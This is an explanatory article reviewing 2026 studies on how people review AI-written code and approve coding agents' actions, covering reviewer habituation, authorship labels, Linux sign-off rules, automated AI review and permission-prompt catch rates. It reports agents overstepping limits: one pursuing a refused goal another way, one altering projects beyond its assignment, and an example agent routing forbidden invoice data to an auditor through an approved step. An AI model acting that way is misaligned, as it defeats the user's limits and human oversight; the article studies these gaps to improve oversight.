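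Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written requests. Across the group, approvals rose from 27.9% of the earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% of the latest tenth. These rates are lower than the share of requests that people eventually merge because many reviews only leave comments. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Approvals of human-written requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

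Yu and colleagues argue that this looks more like habit than justified trust, because reviewers with good reason to trust the code would approve more of it but inspect it just as closely. The argument is weaker than it seems, because reviewers mostly comment on problems and would write fewer comments on better code even if they read every line. All four main agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no direct measure of whether the code improved. The median time from opening a request to its review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may mean reviewers had more requests waiting.

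These results can also fit with those of Agarwal and colleagues. More requests may now get some review while each review becomes lighter.

The number of fixes needed after the merge is a better test of review. In *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), 3.7% of merged agent requests needed a verified fix within 30 days, compared with 2.3% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' requests (plausible range 1.10 to 2.39). More errors seem to have got through in the AI-written code, but without a count of the errors reviewers removed before the merge, we can't tell whether the agents made more errors or reviewers caught a smaller share.

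### Labelling the AI-made parts

A label could show reviewers which parts of a larger change AI wrote. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested such labels with 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*. Participants reviewed four short files as pull requests while a device tracked their eyes. The files came from human-written software that predates ChatGPT, but the researchers labelled some segments as the work of a fictional AI tool and added the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each segment was labelled for some participants but not for others, so the researchers could compare how people looked at the same code with and without the label.

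Participants looked at complex code for longer when it was labelled. The label added about five seconds to a six-line segment that otherwise took 15 seconds, and 15 seconds, or 60%, to a 25-line segment. It made little difference to code that took less than about 20 seconds to review.

The researchers also measured how far participants' eyes jumped from one resting point to the next. Short jumps suggest careful reading and long ones suggest skimming. The label didn't change the length of the jumps, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants spent more time on the labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly. Many participants, however, had said they were more thorough.

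Eye movements are an indirect measure of scrutiny. Someone can think harder about a line, or read it twice, without moving their eyes in shorter jumps. Participants may also have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt, which several did repeatedly. Khojah and colleagues had put faults in the files to make the task realistic, but they didn't measure how many of these faults participants found, so we don't know whether the label helped anyone catch an error. They do cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code tended to find more bugs.

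The label also changed what some participants looked for. Most said they used the same criteria for all the code, but the other 12 changed their criteria according to the mistakes they expected. Those who trusted AI more looked for untidy or inconsistent code, while those who trusted it less looked for logic errors. A label might therefore work better if it also listed the mistakes the tool tends to make.

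### Who may sign off AI-assisted code

Many reviewers care less about whether AI wrote the code than about whether a person will take responsibility for it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Respondents were more willing to review an AI-written pull request if it was limited in scope, explained its purpose and included evidence of testing. They also wanted someone to answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. The paper cites Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI assistance, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

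The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has one of the clearest rules on approving AI-written code. Anyone who submits a change must add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name. The project's documentation on AI coding assistants forbids AI agents from adding this line, because only a human can legally certify what it stands for. The person who signs must review all the AI-generated code, check that it meets the licensing requirements, and take full responsibility for the contribution. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the AI tool.

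The sign-off certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The certificate doesn't mention reading or testing the code, so the duty to review comes only from the AI guidance. Someone who has carried out a technical review can record it with a different line, "Reviewed-by". Maintainers can use an "Acked-by" line to show that they accept a change. If the change affects several parts of the kernel, this line usually covers only the maintainer's own part.

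These lines are still only claims, but they are more specific than a single "Approve" button. The "Assisted-by" line is less precise than the labels in the eye-tracking experiment because it covers the whole change without showing which code the AI wrote.

### Automated review as an aid

Some companies now have AI systems check code before a person approves it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) describes a tool that uses several AI agents to look for bugs in a pull request, filter out false alarms and rank the remaining bugs by severity. The tool doesn't approve pull requests itself. Anthropic reports that 16% of its own pull requests received substantive review comments before it adopted the tool, and 54% afterwards.

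People may have read the other 84% too, because a sound change may need no comment. But if the code was similar in both periods, the increase from 16% suggests that people had been missing a lot. In one case, a one-line change looked routine but would have stopped users logging in to a service. The engineer said they wouldn't have caught it on their own.

The 54% presumably includes the tool's own comments, so it doesn't show that people began reviewing more carefully. They might read less if they expect the tool to find the bugs. Anthropic, which sells the tool, also says that engineers marked less than 1% of its findings as incorrect. That figure resembles an approval rate and doesn't count the bugs the tool missed. Engineers may also ignore a bad finding without marking it.

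In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. If it still uses the tool on nearly every request, Claude is checking code that Claude wrote most of the time, and the reviewing model may miss the same problems the writing model missed. Agents also review their own work in open-source projects. Zhong and colleagues found that this happened in 94% of the conversations in which agents reviewed AI-written code.

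AI reviewers may also focus on different problems than people do. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) analysed 2,000 reviews from one AI system and found that security accounted for 19.1% of human reviews but 2.0% of the AI's. The AI wrote far more about coding standards and design. If a person left the whole review to this system, security would probably get less attention, but a person who knew about the gap could focus on security themselves.

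In the open-source projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, programmers adopted 16.6% of the changes suggested by AI agents and 56.5% of those suggested by people. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's figure of less than 1%, since a correct suggestion may not be worth adopting.

### Approving an agent's actions

AI coding agents also run commands that can delete files or change settings on the user's computer. Many agents ask for permission first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent rejected 3% of requests to take a single action and 39% of plans presented for approval.

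Most commands are harmless, so approving 97% of them could be sensible. To find out whether people would notice a dangerous one, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and in each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no harm.

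Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had seen 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to explain why an automated check would replace most of the prompts by default. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped only six (5%) of the 116 commands it missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Using both the testers and the check would therefore have raised the overall catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

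The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone whose files were at risk. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its automated check was better than human review, and it doesn't report how often either method blocked harmless commands in the experiment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

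Many users had already found ways to avoid the approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them, and about half of the active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance. Many of these rules were so broad that they allowed practically anything.

### How programmers say they decide

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 48% believed that they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

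About 77% of respondents check more carefully if the agent asks to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so if the request is unexpected. They are more relaxed about actions that only read files and about agents that work in an isolated environment. Many also refuse some requests outright, such as access to sensitive data. These are reasonable ways to save attention, and they should have helped Anthropic's testers, since the dangerous command was meant to be obvious. But they only work if people notice what kind of request they are looking at. After dozens of similar prompts, many may not, much as people stop reading online terms that all look the same.

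Time pressure also affects how much programmers read. One interviewee said that if they had three hours to deliver something, they would read none of the code, test whether it worked and ship it.

Refusing a request may not achieve what the user wants, either. Another interviewee turned down several requests from an agent, but it carried on another way. They couldn't tell whether the new method respected the limits they had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues suggest that software should distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

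### Does splitting up approvals help?

Asking for separate decisions isn't enough to ensure review. Each permission prompt covers a single action, but people approved nearly all of them, and most testers missed the dangerous one. Users were 13 times as likely to reject a plan, which covers many steps. A plan also describes the work in terms of what the user asked for, while a command may mean little without its context.

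But we can't conclude that people review plans better. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design or have changed their mind about the task. Anthropic's experiment put the dangerous command in a permission prompt, not in a plan, so there is no catch rate for plans to compare with the 13.6%. Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep to it. An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study asked an agent to change one project but gave it access to a whole workspace, and it changed other projects too.

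Approving each step separately can also hide problems that appear only when the steps are combined. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who lets an agent send summary totals, but no other data, to an auditor. The agent copies detailed invoice records into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

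Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer saw one version and made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
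| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect may also have helped, but with only 20 people per version, the difference between the last two rows could be chance. Even with the best version, volunteers approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests. They might well miss more in ordinary work, where such requests are much rarer.

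The extra information also roughly doubled the time per decision. Programmers can spend that time on a few important actions, such as sending data outside the company, but not on hundreds of prompts a day. Writing rules in advance for what an agent may do doesn't necessarily work better. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules that participants wrote themselves stopped fewer of the actions that went too far than requiring approval for each action did.
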